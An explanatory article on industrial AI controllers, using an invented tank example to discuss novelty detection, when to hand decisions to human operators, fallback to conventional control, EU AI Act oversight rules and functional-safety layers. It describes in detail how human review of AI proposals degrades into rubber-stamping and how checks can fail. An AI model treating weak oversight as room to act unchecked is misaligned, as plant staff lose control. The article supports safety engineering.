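# Why industrial AI controllers hand unfamiliar decisions to people: novelty detection, safe fallback and human review

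## Learned controllers and the limits of their operating data

Industrial plants run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and controllers adjust valves, pumps and motors to keep those measurements where engineers want them. Engineers traditionally wrote a controller's behaviour as equations and rules. A learned controller gets its behaviour from a mathematical model that engineers have fitted to data from the plant's past operation or from a simulator. Some chemical plants, cooling plants and power networks now run partly under learned controllers. The data cover only some of the conditions a plant can get into, and it is difficult to decide what should happen in the others.

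### A tank and its controls

An invented example plant has a single tank, 4 metres tall and 2 square metres in floor area. A corrosive solution flows in from a unit upstream and leaves through a valve near the bottom, which feeds an evaporator that boils off water with steam. The level should stay near 2 metres. If the tank overflows, corrosive liquid spills onto the floor, and if it runs empty, the evaporator's tubes dry out and overheat.

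Three devices do the routine work. In its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems, NIST, the US standards agency, describes them as a sensor that measures some physical property, a controller that compares the measurement with a target and computes a response, and an actuator, such as a valve, that acts on the process. The target is the setpoint, here 2 metres. The commonest controller is the PID loop, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

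valve opening = normal opening + Kp × e + Ki × (e accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the level minus the setpoint, and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. With Kp at 50 percentage points per metre, the proportional term opens the valve by an extra 10 points as soon as the level reaches 2.2 metres. The integral term keeps adding to the opening while the level stays high, and the derivative term responds to how fast the level is moving. Many loops leave out the derivative term and are called PI loops. An engineer can work out by hand what this formula will do at any level, including levels the tank has never reached.

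A real plant has hundreds of such loops, linked by a distributed control system. Its supervisory layer sends setpoints to the local controllers, collects their data and displays it on screens in the control room. The operator can change a setpoint, or switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly.

Further protections act as the tank level rises. At 3.0 metres an alarm alerts the operator but takes no other action. At 3.4 metres an interlock, which is a fixed rule, stops the feed pump regardless of commands from the loop or the operator. Both use the same level sensor as the loop. At 3.7 metres the safety instrumented system closes a shut-off valve on the inlet. This system has its own sensor, logic and valve, and serves only to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or contained. NIST notes that such a system is often independent of the ordinary control system,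 so that a failure in one does not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two communicate. Engineers grade its reliability on a scale of safety integrity levels. An automatic move to the safe state is called a trip. A trip that occurs when there was no danger is a spurious trip, and it still causes lost production.

How much time these layers have depends on how fast the level rises, which is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's floor area. If 12 cubic metres an hour flow in and 10 flow out, the level rises 1 metre an hour, so the tank takes an hour to get from its setpoint to the alarm and two hours to overflow.

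### Where a learned controller fits

Learned controllers usually choose setpoints for the simple loops below them. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller's behaviour according to a numerical score for its results. The survey distinguishes a regulatory layer, where PID loops dominate, from a layer above it that adjusts setpoints to meet economic objectives. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning in both layers, but in the regulatory layer many use it to tune or augment the PID loop rather than replace it.

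The tank's level setpoint is a small economic decision. A fuller tank keeps the evaporator supplied if the feed is interrupted, while an emptier one leaves room for a surge. A learned controller could predict the evaporator's steam use at each candidate level and set the level with the lowest steam cost, say 1.9 metres for the next hour, while the PID loop would still move the valve.

Systems built on large language models occupy much the same position. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, placed one above the PI loops of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. The model could move nine setpoints within bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, run one of four audited procedures or order a shutdown, but it could not move valves directly.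 The agent in *OperAItor* (2026) may issue at most three commands in a plan, mainly setpoint changes to eight PI loops within fixed ranges. Such ranges limit how far one bad setpoint can push the plant, but a setpoint within range can still be wrong. *OperAItor* states that a command that passes its format check may still fail to recover the process or avoid a trip.

A plant can use a learned controller in three ways:

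- Advice only. The controller displays a recommendation and the operator decides whether to act on it. The greenhouse system in *IOGRUCloud* (2026) might recommend cutting the night temperature by 1.5 °C, with a stated confidence of 76%, and the grower can accept, dismiss or schedule the change, or ask for an explanation.
- Action after human review. The controller prepares the change, and the control system carries it out only when a person has approved it.
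- Direct action under human supervision. The controller changes setpoints by itself while a person watches and can override it.

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) offers much the same choice between review and supervision as a setting for each class of situation, and limits automatic action to reversible steps that people have authorised in advance. If the operator is busy with something else, a new setpoint waits for their return under review but takes effect under supervision. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, urge caution about letting AI act directly in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

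### The experience base

A learned controller's experience base is the range and combinations of plant conditions and actions in its training data. Suppose the tank's records contain one reading a minute for two years, or just over a million rows. In nearly all of them, the level is between 1.8 and 2.2 metres, the inflow between 8 and 12 cubic metres an hour, and the feed temperature between 20 and 35 °C. The records cover this small region thoroughly but provide almost no information about how the tank behaves at a level of 3 metres.

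Most plant data are like this. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Quality Over Quantity* that continuous plants run at steady state by design, and they repeat an older description of industrial datasets as "data-rich but information-poor". Start-ups and upsets are rare. If the tank started up twice in those two years and each start-up took six hours, start-ups account for 720 rows, less than a tenth of one per cent. Data preparation can make the data even less varied. Siang and colleagues advise modellers to discard points outside the normal operating range, though they also warn that a crude filter will throw away upsets that might have been useful. Dangerous states are even rarer, because nobody deliberately fills a tank to 3.9 metres and the interlock exists to prevent it.

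An old controller with fixed rules also narrows the data, because it does the same thing every time the plant is in the same state. The records therefore do not show what a different action would have done. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, at one real cooling plant, the outputs of models fitted to such records often did not depend on the actions at all. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of start-ups and product changes, says the key difficulty in learning from historical data is estimating the value of state-action pairs that were never recorded. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) explains that a controller can learn to join fragments of recorded operations into a better sequence, but cannot learn an operation that the records do not contain.

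Feedback can also make the records misleading inside the experience base. Siang and colleagues repeat an example from distillation, where returning more condensed liquid to the column (the reflux) makes the product purer. In data from a column under automatic control, the relation appears reversed because the controller and the operators raise the reflux whenever purity falls. The tank's records can mislead in the same way. Its outlet valve opens when the level is high, so a wide-open valve and a high level occur together in the records, and someone who carelessly fitted a model to them would conclude that opening the outlet fills the tank.

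A simulator can supply conditions that the plant's records lack, as far as its equations match the real equipment.

### Four sources of novelty

A novel input is a set of readings, or a proposed action, outside the experience base. Machine-learning researchers call it "out-of-distribution". The broader problem is that a controller can meet conditions for which its training data are no guide. Such conditions have four common sources, not all of which show up in the readings.

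The simplest unfamiliar situation is a new operating region. For example, the unit upstream might expand and raise the tank's inflow to 16 cubic metres an hour, a third above the highest on record. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes a real process whose modelling data came from a period when the downhole pressure was roughly 75 to 80 kgf/cm². For the next 34 days the pressure was around 85, varying between 80 and 90, and the process's steady-state behaviour was quite different.

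Familiar values can also occur in a new combination. Suppose that in the tank's records the highest inflows always came in summer, with feed at 35 °C. One January the upstream unit runs at full rate and sends 12 cubic metres an hour at 20 °C. Both values are within their recorded ranges, so separate checks would pass them, but the evaporator has never heated that much cold liquid.

Drifting and failed sensors can also mislead a controller. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 2.0 metres while inflow exceeds outflow by 2 cubic metres an hour, the PID loop computes an error of zero and leaves the valve alone. The learned controller receives the most familiar level reading in its records. The alarm and the interlock use the same sensor, so they do not activate. After an hour and 42 minutes, the safety instrumented system trips the plant on its own measurement. Only a person or program that compared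 the flows with the level reading could have detected the fault earlier, by noticing that liquid was accumulating while the reading stayed the same. Sensors fail in ordinary ways, and Siang and colleagues mention pressure taps that plug up through fouling or cold.

The last source is a changed plant. Scale builds up inside the evaporator, so the same liquid at the same rate needs more steam. The level, inflow and temperature all look normal, but their relation to the steam has changed. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes the same problem in soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity the plant cannot measure continuously. Although engineers validate these models before use, their estimates drift away from the process after a change of feedstock, maintenance work or a switch of control policy. Collecting new samples, analysing them in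 a laboratory and retraining the model can then take hours or days. Installing a learned controller may also make its own training data out of date. At a sugar mill discussed in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025), replacing the controller altered the plant's data so much that earlier experiments were no longer relevant for modelling.

### Why the model still returns a number

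A fitted model is a formula that produces an output for any set of input numbers, even inputs unlike the data it was fitted to. For an inflow of 16 cubic metres an hour, the tank's model will return a steam use of something like 3.42 tonnes an hour, with as many decimal places as it gives for usual inflows.

A learned controller's output outside its data depends heavily on how its designers built it. Many neural networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is made up of straight pieces. Many short pieces can follow a curve closely within the data, but the last piece continues in a straight line beyond it. *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020) fitted such a network to the curve y = x² and found that it continued as a straight line outside the training range. If the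 data stopped at x = 2, where the curve has height 4 and slope 4, a straight continuation would reach 16 at x = 5, where the true value is 25. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) tested the pattern systematically. Along lines leading away from the origin, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions almost as soon as they left the data.

Networks built with the tanh function instead level off to a constant outside the range of their training data, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). So two models of the evaporator might fit the records equally well, while one predicts that steam use keeps climbing with inflow and the other that it stops climbing. Neither prediction is based on the physics of evaporators.

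When familiar values occur in a new combination, the model's output is also a guess, because the combination falls in a gap within the recorded ranges. With the stuck sensor or the evaporator with scaled tubes, however, the inputs can fall where the model fits well. Its answer would then be good if the tank really were at 2 metres or the evaporator tubes were clean. The accuracy figure from commissioning doesn't reveal the problem, because engineers measured it on data from the old conditions. A confidence score isn't a reliable check either, since *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a proof that ReLU networks can give arbitrarily high confidence far from their data.

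### Who or what should decide

Something has to set the tank's level when conditions are unfamiliar, even if that only means keeping the last setpoint. In continuous chemical plants today, people mostly do this. Alhazmi writes that control-room operators still handle most abnormal situations once a disturbance has taken the process beyond what its automatic controls assume. There are three main views on whether people should keep doing this when a learned controller is running.

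There are three views on how to deal with decisions that a learned controller's operating data do not cover. The first is that the controller should hand the decision to a person, who can use knowledge of the plant that the data do not contain. The second is that protection should come from fixed automatic equipment, such as interlocks and the safety instrumented system, which works whether or not the controller and the operator have judged the situation correctly. The third is that engineers should extend what the controller can handle, with wider data, better simulators and adaptive models, so that it has fewer decisions to hand over.

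## The case for returning unfamiliar decisions to a person

A learned controller relies only on its instruments and its training data. When an input is novel, the training data help little, and the instruments may be part of the problem. An operator can draw on other sources, and the argument for handing over the decision is that these justify the delay and expense.

### What a person can add

Operators know things that no instrument records. The January feed, 12 cubic metres an hour at 20 °C, is a combination missing from the tank's records, but the operator may have heard at the change of shift that an upstream heater is out for repair until noon. The sensible course is then to change nothing for three hours. An engineer can also reason from physics. If the solution behaves roughly like water, warming 12 tonnes an hour by the missing 15 °C takes about 750 megajoules every hour, or a third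 of a tonne of extra steam, and the engineer can check whether the boiler can spare that much. Neither the operator nor the engineer needs past examples of cold feed at full rate.

People can also inspect the equipment. When the level sensor sticks at 2.0 metres, a field operator can look at the gauge glass on the side of the tank. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training plant staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including human senses and vibration, temperature and voltage readings. The operator has an hour and 42 minutes before the plant trips, which is enough time for the ten-minute walk to the tank. But if the level reading looks familiar, it gives the operator no reason to go.

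A person can question the controller's goal. Engineers designed the tank's controller to minimize steam cost. Once scale has built up in the evaporator, it may be best to stop and clean the tubes, even though that costs far more today than any level setpoint could save. The controller can only set the level, but an operator can ask the production manager for a shutdown.

Finally, an organisation can hold a person responsible. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," write CISA and ASD's ACSC, referring to the part of plant safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI systems that act within operations, proposes expanding a system's autonomy only where each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named owner for escalation. The need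 for accountability is a good argument for having accountable people, but a weaker one for having them make every decision. The engineer who sets the 3.4-metre interlock is as accountable for that setting as an operator is for closing a valve. An operator who has thirty seconds to approve a change they cannot check is held responsible for the result but has little control over it.

### When handing over is worth the cost

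The theory of abstaining comes from pattern recognition, where a machine sorts items into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for a machine that may decline to answer. The machine rejects an item whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds a threshold. If a postal sorter gives a handwritten digit a 55% chance of being a 3 and a 45% chance of being an 8, its best answer has a 45% chance of being wrong, so it rejects the digit if the threshold is below 45%. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection, and lowering it means fewer errors and more rejections. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give tumour diagnosis as a case that needs this reject option, because a misdiagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable answer takes expertise.

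A plant can use the same reasoning with one addition, since whoever takes over may also fail. The calculation needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the controller's action is harmful.
- L is the loss if harm occurs.
- c is the cost of handing over, including staff time and production lost to the delay.
- q is the chance that the person or fallback controller also fails, with the same loss.

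Letting the controller act has an expected cost of p × L. Handing over has an expected cost of c + q × L. Handing over is therefore better when p × L is greater than c + q × L, and dividing both sides by L gives:

p > q + c/L

When q is zero, this is the threshold in Chow's rule. If burning out the evaporator's tubes would cost $1,000,000 and each hand-over costs $2,000, then c/L is 0.2%.

| Chance that the person also fails (q) | Hand over if p exceeds | Roughly |
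|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1 in 500 |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 1 in 10 |

Suppose the controller's proposal for the cold January feed has a 3% chance of causing the damage. Letting the controller act then has an expected cost of $30,000. Handing over to an operator who fails in one of every hundred such cases has an expected cost of $12,000, which is $2,000 for the handover plus $10,000 in expected damage. If the operator fails in one of every ten, the expected cost rises to $102,000, and the plant would do better to let the controller act.

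Here, q should be the operator's failure rate in the conditions that prompted the hand-over. An operator who misjudges one routine adjustment in a thousand may misjudge far more during an upset. The rate also has to include answers that come too late. With 16 cubic metres an hour flowing into the tank and 10 flowing out, the level rises 3 metres an hour. It reaches the alarm after 20 minutes and the interlock after 28, so an operator who returns to the control room after half an hour finds the feed pump already stopped.

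### Why p is hard to estimate outside the data

Chow's rule needs an accurate estimate of the chance of error in each case. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* notes that the probabilities on which the best strategy depends are usually unavailable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes several thresholds related to the classes of data. That may help where engineers have records from which to set the thresholds, but they have no such records for a novel input.

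Showing that p is low takes a lot of evidence. If a controller has made n comparable, independent decisions without causing harm, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. That bound is 1% after 300 harmless decisions and falls to 0.2%, the threshold with a perfect operator, after about 1,500. The tank's controller has made no comparable decisions for an inflow of 16 cubic metres an hour. Its model could still return a figure for p, but that figure would be an extrapolation, like its estimate of steam use.

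Supporters of handing over can reply that engineers should assume p is above the threshold in novel conditions. This is reasonable when the threshold is 0.2% or 1.2%, since few engineers would give odds of 80 to 1 that an untested extrapolation is right. It is much less reasonable at 10.2%, because many novel conditions are harmless. A controller that receives feed two degrees warmer than any on record, for example, will probably do well enough.

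So the argument depends on q, which has the same weakness as p, because no plant has records of operators dealing with an inflow it has never had. The case for a low q has to rest on what people can generally do, such as get more information or shut the plant down, and on their record in past upsets, which includes many mistakes.

### Why permanent harm favours waiting

The size of L depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose a poor level setpoint would waste only $5,000 of steam before the operator reversed it. Then c/L is 40%, and even with a perfect operator the plant should let the controller act unless the controller is more than 40% likely to be wrong. This supports the recommendation in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* to limit automatic action to reversible steps. At the other extreme, people refuse to price some losses, such as a death. As L grows,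 c/L shrinks towards zero, so the cost of handing over stops mattering and the plant only has to compare p with q.

Waiting also keeps the choice open. An operator who holds the setpoint for an hour can still adopt the controller's proposal afterwards, with a laboratory result or a field inspection to go on, whereas the damage to a burned set of tubes cannot be reversed. If the hour costs $2,000, waiting is worthwhile whenever the new information cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. A controller that saves steam on 364 days of the year can still lose more than those savings on the remaining day. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm.

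All this assumes that waiting is safe. If more liquid is flowing into the tank than out of it, holding every setting constant makes the tank overflow.

### What the cyber security agencies advise

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 largely supports returning unfamiliar decisions to a person. They wrote it with other American agencies and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It covers AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of such equipment when no person is in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

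The agencies' advice depends on how directly the AI acts. If it only makes recommendations, staff can pass these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it is updating control logic, the agencies want points at which a person has to intervene, and suggest using safety thresholds, alternative sensor output or changes of state to trigger them. On the tank, the triggers might be a level above 2.6 metres, a mismatch between the level reading and the measured flows, and a switch from normal running to start-up. The mismatch would catch the stuck sensor that doesn't show up in the controller's usual inputs.

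The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. The replacement can be conventional automation or manual operation, and the plant's safety and incident procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The operator therefore need not take control of a valve immediately after a hand-over. The tank could return to a fixed setpoint of 2.0 metres under its PID loop, giving the operator time to find out what had changed.

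Their warning that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them is a reason to prefer human review to human supervision. When the tank's level is rising at 3 metres an hour, a supervising operator has little time to notice that the controller is making matters worse. But review gives no protection against a disturbance already under way.

The agencies add that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A controller that handles nearly everything may therefore slowly raise q in the calculation. The agencies count practice for staff among the benefits of keeping people in the loop.

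The guidance is voluntary, and BP and several security companies contributed to it. It is good evidence of what public agencies consider prudent, but it contains no measurements of how often operators catch an AI system's errors, so it does not establish a value for q.

### What European law asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

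- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

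Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match. A plant controller could meet the article's terms without a person approving each action, provided a human supervisor can understand and stop it. The stop requirement is harder to meet in a plant than in an office, because liquid can keep flowing into a tank after its controller is switched off.

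Many industrial controllers will fall outside the duty. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that the high-risk class includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list. According to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chemical plant's controller could still qualify if it is a safety component of a product that EU product law covers and that needs third-party assessment.

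Lawmakers amended the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A learned controller that reduces a cooling plant's electricity bill is therefore a safety component if its failure could hurt people, but not if independent equipment keeps everyone safe when it fails, so the legal status of the plant's AI may depend on the quality of its other protections.

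The Commission issued its draft guidelines in May, before the amendment. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the guidelines apply the infrastructure category only where the operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

The European Commission's examples can be hard to tell apart. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if the system detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, reasoning that this only enriches the operator's decision. A grid company could reasonably describe one product either way. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded,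 gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the infrastructure category and August 2027 for safety components of regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installs a high-risk controller before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards may never have to meet these duties for it.

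### When approval becomes a formality

The main practical objection to human review is that operators stop checking requests properly when most are false alarms. Suppose a novelty detector on the tank wrongly flags 1% of the hours in a year, or 88 hours, and correctly flags two. The operator receives 90 requests, each of which takes half an hour to check properly but only five seconds to approve unchecked. When a request about a real novelty arrives, the operator has good reason to expect another false alarm. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to understand how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, and in this example the ratio is 44 to 1.

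The AI Act tries to address automation bias by making overseers aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Their criticism applies to the tank, because a warning about over-reliance does not reduce the 90 requests. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works. A speaker named Walter, quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking.

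The hand-over rule shows how much damage this does. When a reviewer only approves or blocks the controller's proposals, q depends on p. If the reviewer catches a share d of the harmful ones, then q is (1 − d) × p, leaving aside good proposals blocked by mistake. Putting this into the rule gives:

p > c / (d × L)

Review is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.22% if the reviewer catches nine in ten harmful proposals, or 2% if the reviewer catches one in ten. If the reviewer approves everything, d is zero and review is not worthwhile at any value of p, because the plant pays $2,000 for a signature and a slight delay to the same action.

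Too many review requests can make the process cost more than it saves, even with a vigilant reviewer. If each of the two real cases carries a 3% chance of a $1,000,000 loss, a reviewer who prevents 90% of the harm saves $54,000 a year on average, but ninety reviews cost $180,000. If better screening cut the requests to ten and still included both real cases, the reviews would cost $20,000, which is less than they would save.

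The best reply to the objection is therefore to ask for review rarely and supply good evidence each time. Dai and colleagues propose responses that escalate in steps. When a monitored signal crosses a hard limit, the system restricts the controller's actions. If the breach persists, a conservative policy takes over. The system waits for a person to authorise an action only in a sustained high-risk state. They would set the thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms and delay against reviewers' workload, and log the state, trigger, action and reason at every step. They do not report a trial of this design in a working plant.

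On the tank, the system might first respond to an unusual inflow by restricting the level setpoint to between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. After 15 minutes it would return the setpoint to 2.0 metres, and it would call the operator only if the level kept moving away from that value. The request should state which reading lies outside the experience base and by how much, what the controller proposes, how long the operator has, and what will happen if nobody answers. Unlike a bare request to approve a setpoint of 1.9 metres, a message like "inflow 16, highest on record 12, alarm in 20 minutes" gives the operator something to check against a flow meter.

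Dai and colleagues, writing about hospitals, call review by a second AI model a weak safeguard because that model often shares the first one's data and blind spots. In the tank example, a checking model trained on the same two years of records would have no more data on an inflow of 16 than the controller has. Plants can limit the cost of human review by confining intensive review to an introductory stage, when operators are watching closely anyway, as in the six-month review period at the Japanese refiner ENEOS.

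Restricting review means some novel conditions will not reach a person in time for a decision. The fallback controller will handle some of these, and the learned controller will handle those the detector misses. Raising the detector's threshold to spare the operator 80 false requests also makes the detector more likely to miss one of the two real ones. During the hours when it misses a novel condition, the plant depends on its interlocks and safety instrumented system.

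## The case for automatic protection that relies on neither the AI nor the operator

A plant's last layer of protection has to work when the learned controller is wrong and the operator has not noticed. Functional-safety engineers, who design and maintain this layer, argue that neither a learned controller nor a person in a hurry is dependable enough for the job. They want equipment that is simple enough to analyse completely, separate from the controls it backs up, and easy to test.

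Doubts about relying on people have some official support. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) warn that operators may stop monitoring an AI system because it usually works well, and so no longer be an effective backup. People can also intervene wrongly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road and takes over from a self-driving car because it is going so cautiously.

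### Layers of protection

Engineers arrange protection in layers, so that each layer can stop an accident that the earlier ones failed to prevent. The layers for the example tank are:

1. Process design. The tank normally runs half full, which leaves room for 4 cubic metres of surplus liquid. A smaller feed pump would slow any overfilling.
2. Basic control. The PID loop holds the level at the setpoint that the learned controller has chosen.
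3. Alarm and operator, at 3.0 metres. The operator can cut the feed.
4. Interlock, at 3.4 metres. It runs in the ordinary control system.
5. Safety instrumented system, at 3.7 metres.
6. Relief and containment. A pressurised vessel has a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open. An open tank can have an overflow pipe to a catch basin, but the example tank has none.

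If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. *Functional Safety*, a university teaching text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the example of a tank whose outlet closes unexpectedly once a year, and pressure builds up. A shutdown function that fails one time in 100 and a relief valve that fails one time in 10 reduce the frequency of over-pressure to once in 1,000 years (1 × 1/100 × 1/10 per year).

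For the example tank, suppose that once a year the upstream unit sends a surge too large for the outlet valve to pass. The later layers have these assumed chances of failing:

| Layer | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | 1 in 10 |
| Interlock | 1 in 10 |
| Safety instrumented system | 1 in 200 |

The tank then overflows 1 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/200 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. If the owner will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years, the design is good enough.

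An analyst can use no better figure than 1 in 10 for the interlock. Lundteigen explains that analysts credit the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and with none when that system caused the problem. This rule disadvantages learned controllers because they act through the ordinary control system. If bad setpoints from the tank's controller caused one dangerous rise in level a year, the interlock would get no credit for those events. The calculation would then be 1 × 1/10 × 1/200, or one overflow in 2,000 years, and the design would fail the assessment.

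AI can also put extra demands on protective equipment indirectly. The nuclear regulators imagine a system that analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on a power station's turbine. The turbine then has more needless trips. Each one can trip the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended. Separate protection limits the harm a poor controller can do, but more dangerous situations still lead to more accidents.

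### How a shared sensor breaks the multiplication

Suppose the level sensor shared by the tank's PID loop, alarm and interlock sticks once in ten years while liquid is accumulating. A stuck reading disables both the alarm and the interlock, so the tank would overflow at a frequency of 1/10 × 1/200, or once in 2,000 years. Adding the overflows from surges gives about one in 1,800 years, more than five times the tolerable frequency. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor could use the same table to calculate 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/200, or one overflow in 200,000 years.

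With a second sensor for the alarm, the operator would have a nine in ten chance of stopping the overfilling, and stuck sensors would cause one overflow in 20,000 years. Surges also cause one in 20,000 years, so the total would be one in 10,000 years, which just meets the owner's limit. Connecting the safety instrumented system to the shared sensor to save money would allow an overflow every ten years.

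Separate sensors can still fail together, because they sit in the same corrosive liquid and the same technician may calibrate them. If whatever blocks the first sensor also blocks the alarm's and the safety system's sensors one time in 20, the tank will overflow about once in 200 years from this cause alone. Nobody can confirm a figure like once in 20,000 years by watching a single tank, so the engineer's confidence in it depends on the evidence that the layers are independent.

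A learned model can create the same weakness. If a plant replaces a level sensor with a model that estimates the level from other readings and feeds the estimate to both the controller and the alarm, one bad extrapolation makes both fail.

### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards govern most of this work. IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and manufacturers use it to develop and certify products. IEC 61511 covers the process industry, where plant owners and engineering companies use it to assemble those products into working systems.

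Both standards use safety integrity levels, or SILs, to set how dependable a safety function must be. A level applies to one function, such as closing the tank's inlet valve at 3.7 metres, not to a whole control system. For functions needed less than once a year on average, known as low-demand operation, dependability is measured by the chance that the function fails when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, it is measured by the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

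| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly rate expressed as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

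The tank's safety function, at 1 in 200, falls in the SIL 2 band. This figure depends partly on how often the function is tested. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the function is out of order at any given moment is 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200. Testing every six months would reduce this to 1 in 400. Lundteigen points out that more frequent tests compensate for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable.

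If a plant relied only on its learned controller to prevent overflows, the controller would belong in the continuous column. An overflow at most once in 10,000 years would put it in the SIL 3 band. By the 3/n rule for harmless decisions, the owner would need 30,000 years of operation without an overflow to be 95% confident of meeting that target. For the separate safety function, 600 successful tests would support a failure probability of 1 in 200 per demand, and companies can pool test records for the same equipment from many plants. The main practical advantage of a device that does one simple thing on demand is that companies can collect enough evidence of its reliability.

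### Why a fitted model is hard to certify

The SIL bands deal best with random failures, such as a valve jamming from corrosion. Software failures are systematic, which means they follow predictably from a cause such as a design mistake and stop only when someone changes the design or the procedures around it. A SIL therefore also sets requirements for how engineers write, check and document software, which get stricter at higher levels.

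A fitted model's errors are systematic. If the tank's model underestimates the steam needed at an inflow of 16 cubic metres an hour, it will do so whenever those conditions recur. How often it fails therefore depends on how often those conditions occur. If they have never occurred, their frequency cannot be estimated from the plant's records. In 2024 the nuclear regulators wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

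Duplication works well against random failures. Two inlet valves that each jam one time in 20 will both jam only one time in 400 if their failures are independent. But two copies of the same model give the same wrong answer. Different models may make different mistakes, though their mistakes overlap more if they share training data.

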